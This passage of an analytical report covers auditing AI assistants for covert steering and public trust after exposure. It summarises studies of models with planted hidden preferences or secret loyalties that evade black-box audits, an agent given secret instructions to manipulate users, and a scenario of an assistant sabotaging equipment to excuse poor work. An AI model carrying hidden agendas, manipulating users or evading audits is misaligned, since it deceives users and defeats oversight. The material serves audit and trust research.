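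Using only ordinary conversation, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts, with ten guesses allowed per attempt. The best tool raised the success rate to 58%. It had a second model write many openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the chat format, which users can't do in a normal chat window. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models and slightly hindered the investigator with others. On the group hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was only 22%.

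One of the 14 behaviours shows how an auditor might find personalised steering. The model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everybody else normally, so the investigator rarely noticed the favouritism. Another tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and some of the users it wrote worked at Anthropic, so the investigator did not have to guess which users to imitate. It followed this up and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

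### A model that prefers Fanta

Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, trained a small Llama model to favour Fanta when the subject was relevant and to behave normally otherwise. Two automated auditors each talked to it in 30 sessions and identified the preference in 33% and 17% of them, respectively. On every question, even one about history, the altered model gave possible next words slightly different probabilities than the original model did. The researchers then used this difference, which is not visible in the text.

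They attached a small set of adjustable numbers to a copy of the original model and trained these to imitate the altered one on unrelated questions. These numbers were too few to copy every difference between the two models, so they mostly captured the most consistent one, the preference for Fanta, without the restraint that had kept it out of other conversations. The resulting model mentioned Fanta so readily that the two auditors succeeded in 100% and 67% of sessions. On a model from a different family, the first auditor improved only from 8% to 47%.

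This method requires the original model and the probabilities behind each answer, which a developer has but someone using a chat app does not. Talaei and colleagues also planted the preference in a way that suits their detector, and they warn that the detector may work less well on slants introduced in other ways.

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports another encouraging result from inside a model. The paper describes two models trained to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and identifies a pattern of internal activity tied to phrases such as "signature mousse cakes". But the pattern was found by comparing conversations that triggered the promotion with others that did not. An auditor who already had such conversations would have solved most of the problem.

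### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

Nearly all the evidence on these tools comes from slants that researchers planted, and some planted slants are easier to find than others. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small models, each with one of three quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of tools that read internal activity still varied greatly with the training method. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers mixed it into the model's normal post-training, as a company would probably do, and harder still when the model had learned it from another model's answers.

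*Pando* (2026) reports that most tools for inspecting a model's internals added little to what an auditor could learn by questioning it. The better ones improved predictions of the model's behaviour by 3 to 5 percentage points. Some newer tools look stronger. One described in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) helped an investigator find hidden behaviours in 83% to 91% of attempts, up from 42% to 44% without it. However, it was tested on AuditBench models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions, and Sheshadri and colleagues had found such models easier to audit than those that learned from examples. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally.

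Checking the training data avoids some of this uncertainty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favour a particular politician in narrow circumstances. When auditors did not know which politician the models favoured, none of five standard questioning techniques revealed the loyalty. When they did know, the best technique revealed it in at most 17% of tries. An inexpensive AI model that read random samples of the training data did much better. When an eighth of the data was tainted, five of the seven examples it rated most worrying were tainted. When about 3% was tainted, one of the three it rated most worrying was.

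Those examples were extreme enough to alarm a reader. Training examples that politely recommend one brand of laptop would not stand out, so a reviewer would need to count brands across the whole collection. Even counting would miss the preference for Fanta, which Talaei and colleagues passed on through the probabilities attached to unrelated text, using no examples that mentioned the drink.

### Published prompts, leaks and staff

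In all the methods so far, auditors study the model to work out whether somebody has steered it. They can also check directly by reading a company's own instructions and documents. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* states that every conversation on its website includes a system prompt with explicit instructions on political neutrality. Outsiders can read such a prompt, and they can also test the model with and without it, as The New York Times did with Grok's.

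Auditors need no technical skill to use disclosures, but they see only what somebody chose to reveal. In July 2025, the prompt xAI had published was not the one in use. If a user gets an assistant to print its hidden instructions, an auditor can partly check them by giving the same model the printed text as its instructions and comparing its answers with the assistant's.

Leaked documents can reveal motives and plans, as those from Russia's Social Design Agency did, but they may not show whether the plans worked. Employees can explain why a company preferred one version of a model to another, a reason that may not be written down anywhere. But they risk their jobs by talking, and perhaps only a handful of people in a large company would know the reason. Outsiders also have to check what employees tell them.

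A tip is most useful when it narrows the auditor's search. If an employee said that an assistant favours one laptop maker when students ask, the auditor could test that claim directly, and a few hundred matched answers might be enough to confirm it.

### Why a biased answer does not prove intent

An assistant may favour a large advertiser's laptops simply because they are well known. Monaco and colleagues found that popular brands appeared up to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. The effect was about as strong with web search off as with it on, so much of the favouritism probably came from training. An auditor who found an advertiser appearing twice as often as the average brand would therefore have found nothing unusual.

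A slant can even go against the owner's interests. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a task about an AI bubble in which Google's Gemini models were biased against Google. It is hard to believe that anyone at Google asked for that. Srivastav and colleagues also looked for their ten categories in real products and found all ten. Their example of emotional manipulation is Grok 3 mocking a user for ordering a family-size pizza. The reply was cruel, but it is not evidence of an agenda, and the term "hidden intentions" implies more than the study can establish.

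An experiment can show what caused a slant without showing that anyone intended it. If a researcher switched an ad campaign on and off at random and the recommendations changed with it, that would show the campaign affected them, but perhaps only because the assistant had read the advertiser's new web pages. To prove intent, the auditor would need an instruction, a contract or a record of somebody choosing the slanted version. Many purposes don't require that proof. A student who overpays because of a slanted recommendation loses the same amount whether or not anyone intended the slant, and the EU's ban on manipulative AI can apply without intent. But a public accusation of secret advertising should rest on more evidence than a lopsided set of answers.

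### What more access would change

Srivastav and colleagues argue that the European ban assumes an ability to detect manipulation that no one has yet. Better detectors would help, and so would giving auditors access to more of the information the company has.

| What the auditor receives | What it makes possible | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of real conversations | Estimating how often users get steered answers, including on subjects no auditor would think of | Removing personal details may also hide personalised steering |
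| Old versions of the model and its prompts | Comparing answers from before and after a change, such as the introduction of ads | The company may not have kept them |
| The original model and output probabilities | Methods like the one that exposed the taste for Fanta | Some slants may leave too faint a trace |
| Training examples and ratings | Searching for material that favours a particular company or party | Each example may look harmless |
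| Instructions, contracts and records of decisions | Establishing intent | People may avoid writing things down |

Companies have legitimate reasons to hesitate to give auditors access. Conversations with an assistant can be extremely private, and a stolen copy of a leading model would be very valuable. But a company would not have to hand over either one. An auditor could send the company software to run on a random sample of conversations, and receive only the totals. The auditor would then have to make sure that the company had not chosen the sample to make itself look good.

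An auditor would also have to confirm that the model they examined is the one the public uses. They could put the same few thousand questions to both, using ordinary accounts that the company cannot link to the auditor, and check that the answers differ no more than they would between two runs of the same model. They would have to keep checking after the audit, since an operator can change a system prompt in minutes.

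## The argument that exposed abuse will turn people against AI

An audit that exposed a steered assistant would help the people the assistant had misled, but it might also put them off assistants that had not been steered. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse of automation, relying on a system beyond its competence, from disuse, rejecting or neglecting a system that could have helped. If a scandal at one company led the student to stop asking any assistant about laptops, and the student then overpaid in a shop, that would be disuse.

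### Five premises

The argument that abuse will cause a general backlash has five premises:

1. Someone uses AI assistants to manipulate people on a large scale.
2. The public finds out.
3. People blame AI assistants in general, and not only the one that manipulated them.
4. Their distrust makes them rely on assistants less.
5. The distrust lasts after the abuse has stopped.

Several writers have made parts of this argument, but none has made all of it. Barcay (2025), in *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster*, expects companies to put advertising in assistants' answers and calls this "a fundamental breach of trust". He runs the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for less exploitative products. He wants new rules but does not predict that users will leave. Schneier and Sanders returned to the subject in January 2026 with *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*,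 published on Schneier on Security. They call today's AI "fundamentally untrustworthy" because of the priorities of the companies that own it, but they are mostly recommending that people distrust it, rather than predicting that people will.

The later steps of the argument appear in Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly*, an essay on how AI could affect people's ability to work out what is true. Forethought observes that distorting information more can provoke more opposition, and that people who lose trust create new ways of checking what they hear. It presents this as a healthy correction, whereas in the backlash argument the loss of trust is the damage.

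OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made a narrower version of the argument about his own product. He said in October 2025 that if ChatGPT took payment to put a worse hotel above a better one, that would be "probably catastrophic for your relationship with ChatGPT" (Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*). According to Barchart's *Sam Altman Is Open to Ads on ChatGPT*, he has also called changing the model's output for money a "trust-destroying moment". But users who turned against ChatGPT might simply switch to Claude or Gemini.

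Each of the five premises could fail even if the ones before it hold. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the probability of a lasting general backlash would be 0.7⁵, or about 17%. The 70% is invented, but the calculation shows how an argument can sound plausible at every step and still be unlikely as a whole.

There is already good evidence of steering on a modest scale, such as Grok's rule about Musk and Trump, and the requests that 31 companies hid behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Nobody has shown that a major developer secretly manipulates its users on a large scale, so that part of the argument is still a prediction.

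### Abuse that nobody notices

Barcay also says that advertising inside a conversation is "virtually impossible to detect", and most participants in Tang and Shin's experiment missed it. But people cannot resent something they don't know about, so the first two premises are in tension. The most harmful steering may stay hidden, while the public hears mainly about clumsy attempts like Grok's.

People are also bad at noticing on their own that an assistant is misleading them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked participants 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an adviser. In the first four conversations, the AI adviser always argued for the correct answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then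 measured how often it persuaded participants in the fifth.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48% respectively, but Jones and colleagues concluded that the two were equally persuasive. Participants started out trusting the AI and became warier only when they saw evidence of mistakes.

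These were puzzles with little at stake, and people may be more careful with their own money. But laptop buyers seldom get feedback on what an assistant left out, so the public would usually have to learn about steering from an auditor, a journalist or an employee.

A large scheme does have more ways of becoming known, because it involves more staff, more contracts and more answers for outsiders to compare. Even a small risk of a leak adds up. If a scheme had a 2% chance of leaking each month, the chance that it had leaked within five years would be

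1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

Hiding abuse may therefore only delay a backlash, though a subtle slant that only two or three people know about might never become public.

People can also become suspicious without proof. Schneier and Sanders mention "rampant speculation" among users who believed they were seeing paid placements in ChatGPT's responses. They wrote this before OpenAI started its advertising test, and there is still no evidence that anyone has paid for a place in those responses. A backlash could therefore begin with a false accusation, which an honest developer would have trouble disproving.

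### Blaming one assistant or all of them

The best evidence that distrust spreads comes from two experiments in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024). In the first, 720 Americans read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software on the company's equipment to give itself an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted its colleagues' work. In the other, it installed ordinary software and did its job.

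Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of the same kind in general, were to behave immorally. On a scale from 1 to 7, the sabotage raised the rating for the chatbot involved from 2.63 to 4.53 and the rating for chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93, an increase about three-fifths as large. Misconduct by one human assistant also worsened the ratings of human assistants in general, and the difference between humans and chatbots was not statistically significant.

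The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs or all humans. The sabotage still worsened people's view of AIs in general, but it no longer affected their view of humans. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans are. They also describe 13 earlier experiments by Longoni and others, with more than 3,000 participants, on mistakes in government welfare programmes. An AI's mistake lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human official's mistake lowered their opinion of other officials.

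Manoli and colleagues warn that misconduct by one AI could reduce trust even in AIs that others deploy responsibly. Their experiments support only part of this claim, because they measured judgements of moral character and not whether people would stop using a chatbot. Unlike real scandals, the story they used also included no company to blame, since Ezal, the AI in it, had no maker, owner or competitors. When Grok praised Hitler, people could blame xAI or Musk, and they could see that other assistants had not done the same. Manoli and colleagues also cite research in which people blamed service robots less than the firms that deployed them.

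People seem especially likely to blame a company for steering, because somebody has to want the answer to be slanted. However, someone who hears that a company secretly sold its assistant's recommendations may reason, without confusing one AI with another, that every other company has the same temptation. That inference would be sensible if most assistants depended on advertising, but unfair to one that did not. The experiments would be more useful if they named the company and its motive and let participants choose between that company's assistant, a rival's and no assistant at all.

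### What people did when warnings exposed the manipulation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond when they learn that they are being manipulated. In the experiment, 488 Americans asked an AI agent for advice on a topic such as overwork or whether to trust companies with their data. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and had secret instructions to push each person towards a harmful view. It could use 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery and appeals to authority, and it backed off when someone resisted.

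The control group of 250 people saw an ordinary chat window. The other 238 used DISARM, an interface that interrupted them after the third reply with a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked every reply that used one of the tactics. Participants could click on the reply to see the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

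On a 100-point scale, people without warnings moved 15.3 points towards the view the agent was promoting, while people with warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The difference was similar across all eight topics.

The warnings also lowered people's opinion of the agent's ethics, more than they lowered people's intention to act on its advice. The warned group rated the agent's ethics at 2.81 out of 7, compared with 4.59 in the control group, a gap of 0.85 standard deviations. They rated their intention to act on at least some of its advice at 3.23, compared with 4.24, a gap of 0.52 standard deviations. But their beliefs moved much less than the control group's, so some of the advice they planned to follow may have been harmless.

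Even with the warnings on screen, participants confronted the agent about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They disputed the substance of what it said in 28.4% and offered no resistance in 40.5%. Everyone had to send at least seven messages, so the experiment cannot show how many people would have ended the conversation early, which is the reaction that matters most for a backlash.

At the end, the researchers told both groups about the agent's instructions and hidden aim. The control group's intention to follow the advice then fell from 4.24 to 3.63, still above the warned group's level before the announcement. A scandal that breaks after people have absorbed the advice may therefore reduce its influence less than a warning during the conversation would. In the eBook experiment, too, most of the buyers who had kept a promoted book still kept it after the debriefing.

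Smith and colleagues also asked about AI assistants in general, before the conversation and again after revealing the agent's aim. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement about AI assistants in general | Control group, before and after | Warned group, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| They give useful, competent advice | 5.26 → 5.04 | 5.22 → 4.84 |
| They have users' best interests in mind | 4.60 → 4.54 (not significant) | 4.61 → 4.18 |
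| They are honest about what they are trying to do | 5.03 → 4.52 | 4.83 → 4.26 |
| I would act on their advice without double-checking | 3.29 → 2.99 | 3.47 → 3.07 |

Trust fell in both groups, and Smith and colleagues conclude that exposure to a manipulative agent eroded trust in AI generally, with or without warnings. The design does not quite support this. The researchers told all participants about the manipulation before the second ratings, so the control group's ratings do not measure how undetected manipulation affects trust. The study also had no comparison group that talked to an honest agent, and some of the fall might have happened anyway after half an hour of questions about whether an AI had good intentions.

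The results fit the idea that learning about one manipulative assistant makes people somewhat more suspicious of others. But the declines were modest, at most about 0.6 points. Minutes after learning that an assistant had deliberately misled them, participants still mostly agreed that AI assistants give useful advice. Before learning this, few had been comfortable acting on such advice without checking it.

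Nobody could offer DISARM's warnings for a commercial assistant today, because they relied on the agent recording its planned tactics before writing each reply. When the researchers had a language model look for the tactics in the text alone, its judgements hardly agreed with those of two human readers. Until somebody exposes the steering, ordinary users are like the control group, who saw no warnings.

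### Trust after repeated bad advice

A scandal might involve a long series of bad answers instead of one conversation. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, showed 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and an explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong, with explanations written to persuade. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7. When they said they were judging by the explanation, they trusted the wrong answers almost as much as the right ones (4.53 versus 4.59).

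Fan and colleagues report that trust declined as people detected more attacks in a row. The average rating of the next answer was 4.1 after one detected attack and about 2.0 after ten. After runs of good answers, the average rating rose from 4.2 to more than 5.8. Distrust seems to build up with experience and fade with good advice.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers inferred detection from the ratings themselves, counting an attack as detected if the participant gave the answer a trust score of 3 or less. Someone who gave ten such scores in a row probably distrusted nearly everything, so another low score is unsurprising. The evidence of recovery has much the same problem. Only ten of the 40 answers were correct, and the order was random, so almost nobody can have seen ten correct answers in a row. The long runs of good answers were presumably runs of answers that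 participants had rated highly.

Two other results from the experiment avoid this circularity. Whether the previous answer was right or wrong had no significant effect on how much people trusted the next one. And at least 62% of participants gave the same rating of their overall trust in AI before and after the study, even though three-quarters of the answers they saw were wrong. About 10% went from somewhat trusting AI to neutral, while 11% went the opposite way. Participants got no feedback on which answers were wrong, so this is further evidence that bad advice does little to reduce trust when people don't know it is bad.

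Outside the laboratory, most users know that assistants make things up. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all of them in Germany and Switzerland, of whom 187 used language models. Asked how such errors had affected their trust, 49% said it was unchanged, 20% described a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some of the 31% apparently lost trust while filling in the survey, which included an example of an invented answer. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust," and wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT.

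Many users were selective about when to trust an assistant. One said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions outside their own knowledge, but relied heavily on its accuracy for everyday questions and purchases. That policy is reasonable if the danger is random error, because a mistake about a toaster does little harm, but poor if the danger is steering, because advertisers have the most to gain from influencing purchases.

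Individual reactions can be more extreme than these averages. In the pilot for a small study of cybersecurity advice, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), one participant said their trust had been "shattered" after two pieces of bad advice, and stopped trusting the chatbot entirely. Another doubted its firewall setup instructions but still relied on them, perhaps because they had no better source of advice.

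Nearly all of this evidence concerns errors, and people may react more strongly to betrayal. Altman said that users consistently named ChatGPT as their most trusted product from a big technology company, even when it made things up much more often. He explained this by saying that it was at least trying to give them the best answer. If he is right, people forgive mistakes because they assume good intentions, and discovering a secret payment would destroy that assumption. Researchers could test this by giving participants the same bad recommendation, then telling half that it was a mistake and half that a sponsor had paid for it.

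### How long distrust might last

The experiments lasted an hour or less, so they provide almost no evidence about whether distrust lasts after the abuse ends. Forethought expects the behaviour of early AI systems to shape what users expect of later ones, and therefore which AI products companies can sell. On that view, a generation that learned to see assistants as salespeople might not pay extra for an honest one, and few companies would build it. But Forethought also mentions the opposite danger, that people might stay loyal to a flawed early system because they are used to trusting it.

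Forethought adds that AI changes much faster than people and institutions adapt. The public might still be reacting to last year's scandal after assistants have become more honest, or misleading in subtler ways. In either case, its distrust would be badly matched to the current products.

Experience with social media suggests that exposing abuse does not reliably lead to its correction. In *AI Chatbots and Trust* (Schneier on Security), Schneier calls leaving social media unregulated the biggest mistake society made with it. He argues that this mistake has continued despite the exposure of Russian interference in politics and the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. This example concerns lawmakers' failure to act, however, and does not show whether users lost trust.

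Distrust might also change which assistant people use without making them use AI less. Barnes suggested in *Risks from AI persuasion* that people who fear manipulation by someone else's AI would have a reason to expose themselves and their children only to material that matches their ideology. A conservative who heard that ChatGPT had a hidden liberal slant might rely entirely on an openly conservative assistant instead. Fewer people would then hear views that differ from their own.

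### Backlash as a deterrent

The threat of a backlash may do some good even if the backlash never comes, because a company that expects one has a reason to be honest. Suppose a company considers secretly selling places in its assistant's recommendations. Let *g* be the profit from the scheme, *p* the chance of exposure, and *L* what the company would lose if exposed, including departing customers, fines and legal costs. If it cares only about money and is neutral about risk, it gains from steering when

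g > p × L

Suppose a company has 20 million users, each worth $40 in future profit. The scheme would earn $30 million and has a 10% chance of exposure. If exposure would drive half the users to rivals, *L* is 10 million × $40, or $400 million. The expected loss is 10% of that, or $40 million. This is more than the scheme would earn, so the company stays honest.

This result depends on users having a better alternative and being willing to switch. If they have built their routines around the assistant and it holds years of their notes and preferences, many will stay despite their anger. If only a fifth of them would leave, the company would lose $160 million if exposed, and the expected loss would fall to $16 million, making the scheme profitable.

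If a scheme takes years to leak, users have years to become dependent on the assistant, so the company may face its critics when its customers are least able to leave. A company could also stay honest while it builds its user base and start selling recommendations later, when it has less to fear.

Distrust that spreads to other assistants also weakens the deterrent, because rivals bear part of the loss. If people conclude that all assistants take secret payments, they have little reason to switch to a rival, but some may give up on assistants altogether. Suppose a tenth of all users do so, and the rivals have 80 million users between them, each worth as much as one of the guilty company's users. The guilty company loses 2 million users, or $80 million, while its rivals lose 8 million, or $320 million.

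| Reaction to exposure | Company's loss (*L*) | Expected loss (*p* × *L*) | Does a $30 million scheme pay? | Rivals' loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of its users switch to rivals | $400 million | $40 million | No | None (they gain users) |
| Dependence: only a fifth switch | $160 million | $16 million | Yes | None (they gain users) |
| Spillover: a tenth of all users give up on assistants | $80 million | $8 million | Yes | $320 million |

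In the last case the industry loses $400 million, the same amount the guilty company alone would have lost in the first. A company that had to bear the whole loss would stay honest, but this one bears only a fifth of it, so it doesn't. The other four fifths fall on its competitors, which economists would call an externality. A backlash against AI in general, the outcome the argument warns about, is therefore also a poor deterrent, because it punishes innocent companies along with the guilty one.

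A regulator could make up the difference with fines. To deter the scheme at a 10% chance of exposure, *L* would have to be at least $300 million, so the fine would need to be at least $140 million in the dependence case and $220 million in the spillover case. Fines work even when users feel unable to leave, but only if a law covers the conduct. Neither the EU's ban on manipulation nor advertising law is likely to cover an owner's political slant.

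Better audits would raise *p* instead. Doubling the chance of exposure to 20% would raise the expected loss to $32 million, enough to deter the company with dependent users. With spillover, the chance would have to exceed 37.5%. Audits that clear honest companies would also give disillusioned users somewhere to go, which would restore some of the loss that dishonest companies could expect from exposure. Schneier and Sanders likewise think trustworthiness could set a company apart from its competitors, if it makes real commitments and others can verify that it keeps them.

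Rivals have reason to act because in the last case they stand to lose $320 million through no fault of their own. They could pay for audits, agree on common standards, or advertise their honesty, as Anthropic did in its Super Bowl campaign. Such advertising might teach customers to tell companies apart, or it might just remind them that assistants can deceive.

The formula is a poor guide to people who are not trying to make money from users. An owner who wants to change an election may accept a large commercial loss to do it. An outsider who plants false pages for assistants to find has no customers to lose, and readers who discover the falsehood may well blame the assistant. Some outsiders might even welcome a backlash. Forethought warns that hostile actors could use AI to cast doubt on the tools that help people understand what is going on. Exposure that turned the public against honest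 assistants would serve that aim.

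## How public trust and use have moved so far

If exposed abuse drives people away from AI, fewer people should eventually use assistants. Since 2024 Americans have become more pessimistic about AI, but they have also used it much more. That period included Grok's scandals, the first ads in ChatGPT and a boycott of OpenAI.

### Trust and use from 2024 to 2026

A Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026 found that 49% used chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*). Pew had reworded the question, but the older version asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, which should have been at least as easy to answer yes to. AP-NORC (2026), Quinnipiac University (2026) and Gallup (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026) have also repeated their questions. AP-NORC surveyed 1,036 adults in July and August.

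| Survey of American adults | Use | Trust | Expected effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, 2024 and 2026 | Use chatbots: 33% → 49% | Little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly: 59% → 59% | Negative for society: 40% (2026) |
| AP-NORC, 2024 and 2026 | Use chatbots daily: 6% → 11% | Confidence in AI's information rose somewhat, but 49% still have little or none | More harm than good: 52% (2026) |
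| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 and March 2026 | Have used AI to research a topic: 37% → 51% | Trust AI's information most or almost all of the time: 22% → 21% | More harm than good in daily life: 44% → 55% |
| Gallup, 2025 and 2026 | No figure | Trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly: 31% → 27% | More harm than good: 31% → 39% |

Estimates of chatbot use differ a lot between pollsters. Pew found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily, more than twice AP-NORC's figure. The two surveys probably differ because they asked different questions, so comparing figures over time is useful mainly within a single survey.

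Public opinion has worsened mostly about what AI will do to people's lives and to society, while opinion of its answers has hardly changed. The pessimism is partly a return to an earlier level, since 40% of Americans told Gallup in 2023 that AI did more harm than good. Pew found that 18% of people had used ChatGPT that year, and 44% had by 2026. Gallup's *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly* (2025) reports that trust in businesses' use of AI was also lower in 2023, at 21%.

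Young adults are the clearest example of people using AI despite distrusting it. Americans under 30 are more likely than any older group to use chatbots (two-thirds do) and to expect AI to harm society (48% do). In Gallup's surveys, the share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in one year.

Trust seems to matter more when people decide whether to get news from an assistant. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a survey covering dozens of countries, 44% of people who used chatbots trusted news from them, compared with 17% of those who didn't. Countries with higher trust also had higher use. People who trust chatbots may be more willing to try them, but trying them may also build trust, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10% worldwide in a year, though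 Press Gazette (2026) reports no rise in Britain or the United States.

People are also asking assistants more questions where steering the answer would matter. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports from OpenAI's data that consumers now ask for advice more often than for help with writing.

### What people say they are worried about

Few surveys ask about manipulation directly. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey that offered non-users five possible reasons, none of which was manipulation. Lack of interest came first, at 83%, followed by concern about personal information (79%) and doubts about accuracy (76%). Someone who suspected that a company had slanted a chatbot's answers might have chosen "accuracy", so the results can't show how common that suspicion is.

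Jobs are a bigger and growing worry. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in Quinnipiac University's polls, and Gallup found a smaller rise, from 73% to 79%. Axios' *The AI perception bubble* links hostility toward AI to concerns about jobs, creative work, the environment and the power of technology companies. For example, when OpenAI took online creators to a luxury retreat, critics attacked the creators for promoting the company and cited its environmental impact, among other things.

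In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 47% of Americans said that the people leading AI development did not represent their interests, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 5% said that they did. Respondents may have been thinking of layoffs as much as slanted answers, but people who already believe this would probably not need much persuading that a company had taken money to slant its assistant's advice.

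Most of these questions are about "AI", which also covers driverless cars and hiring software. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that attitudes depend heavily on where AI is used and on trust in the institution using it. Trust in AI generally could therefore fall because of events that have nothing to do with assistants.

### Grok after July 2025

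Grok's app had its best month after the chatbot's antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025 caused a very public scandal. Daily downloads on Apple devices rose from 52,000 to 197,000 by mid-July, according to MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns*. Daily revenue on those devices reached $419,000 on 11 July, more than four times its level before the scandal, and then settled at around $310,000.

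Grok's gains lasted. According to the investment firm a16z, Grok's mobile use rose by nearly 40% that month. Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* covers the following weeks. In Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), Grok's share of daily users among seven leading chatbot apps rose from 8% in September to 15.3% in February 2026, then fell to 13.5% in March.

Grok might have grown even faster without the scandal over its posts. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and added animated companions, one of them sexually explicit, on 14 July. The better model and the companions drew new users, who more than made up for any the scandal drove away. Many of the people most offended by the posts may never have used Grok; even in 2026, only 8% of American adults did.

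### ChatGPT after the ads

Before the ads arrived, 63% of American adults said in an Ipsos survey that ads in AI search results would make them trust those results less, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* (2026). Forrester predicted that people who dislike ads would pull back in the short term, with 6% moving to a paid plan, and that heavy users would stay.

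ChatGPT's total audience kept growing. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, shortly after the first ads appeared. Sacra cites OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying the figure had reached 1.2 billion by 2 November. In March OpenAI said that it had seen "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and that few people dismissed the ads. It did not name the metrics, and it had an interest in the result.

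These worldwide totals are a weak test of whether ads drove people away, because only Americans on the free and cheapest paid plans saw ads at first. If 3% of them had left, growth elsewhere could have hidden it. OpenAI could run a better test by comparing the change in how often people used ChatGPT in Britain and Brazil after ads arrived there in August with the change over the same period in countries that did not yet have ads.

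ChatGPT's growth had faltered before it introduced ads, so it is hard to tell whether the ads caused later losses. Fortune (2026) reported in early February that ChatGPT's traffic had fallen for two months in a row before recovering in January, while Google's Gemini grew, helped by a new model. OpenAI had also hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), and missed that target before it showed any ads.

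Cancelled subscriptions are also hard to interpret. OpenAI had more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February and said that growth had sped up at the start of the year. Some of the new subscribers may have been paying to avoid ads. Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year* that the company expected a big shift towards its $8 plan, which carries ads. If many people dropped the $20 plan, they may have wanted to save $12.

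Many users seem willing to accept ads in exchange for a free product. In *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026), free users of ChatGPT preferred a version paid for by advertising, while subscribers preferred to keep paying. YouGov found that 21% of recent AI users in Britain were open to ads if the tool stayed free, and another 45% said it depended on how intrusive the ads were. But these findings concern labelled ads that OpenAI announced in advance, so they are weak evidence of how people would react to learning that a company had secretly sold influence over the answers.

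### The boycott of February and March 2026

A much sharper reaction followed OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War on 28 February. The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* reports that Anthropic had refused similar terms over concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

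Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, gives estimates from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled in a day. Daily users fell by 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but were only 2% below the previous week's level. Part of the weekend fall was probably due to fewer people working or studying. Visits to the website were down by 17% on the week, but Lee dates that comparison to 23 February, a Monday, so the weekend may explain part of that drop too.

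The uninstalls continued at a lower level for at least two months. They were 413% higher than a year earlier in March and 132% higher in April, Bonifield (2026) reports. These figures exaggerate the anger, because ChatGPT also had many more users to lose. Its monthly users had grown by 78% in the year to April, so uninstalls per user were up by roughly

2.32 ÷ 1.78 − 1 ≈ 30%

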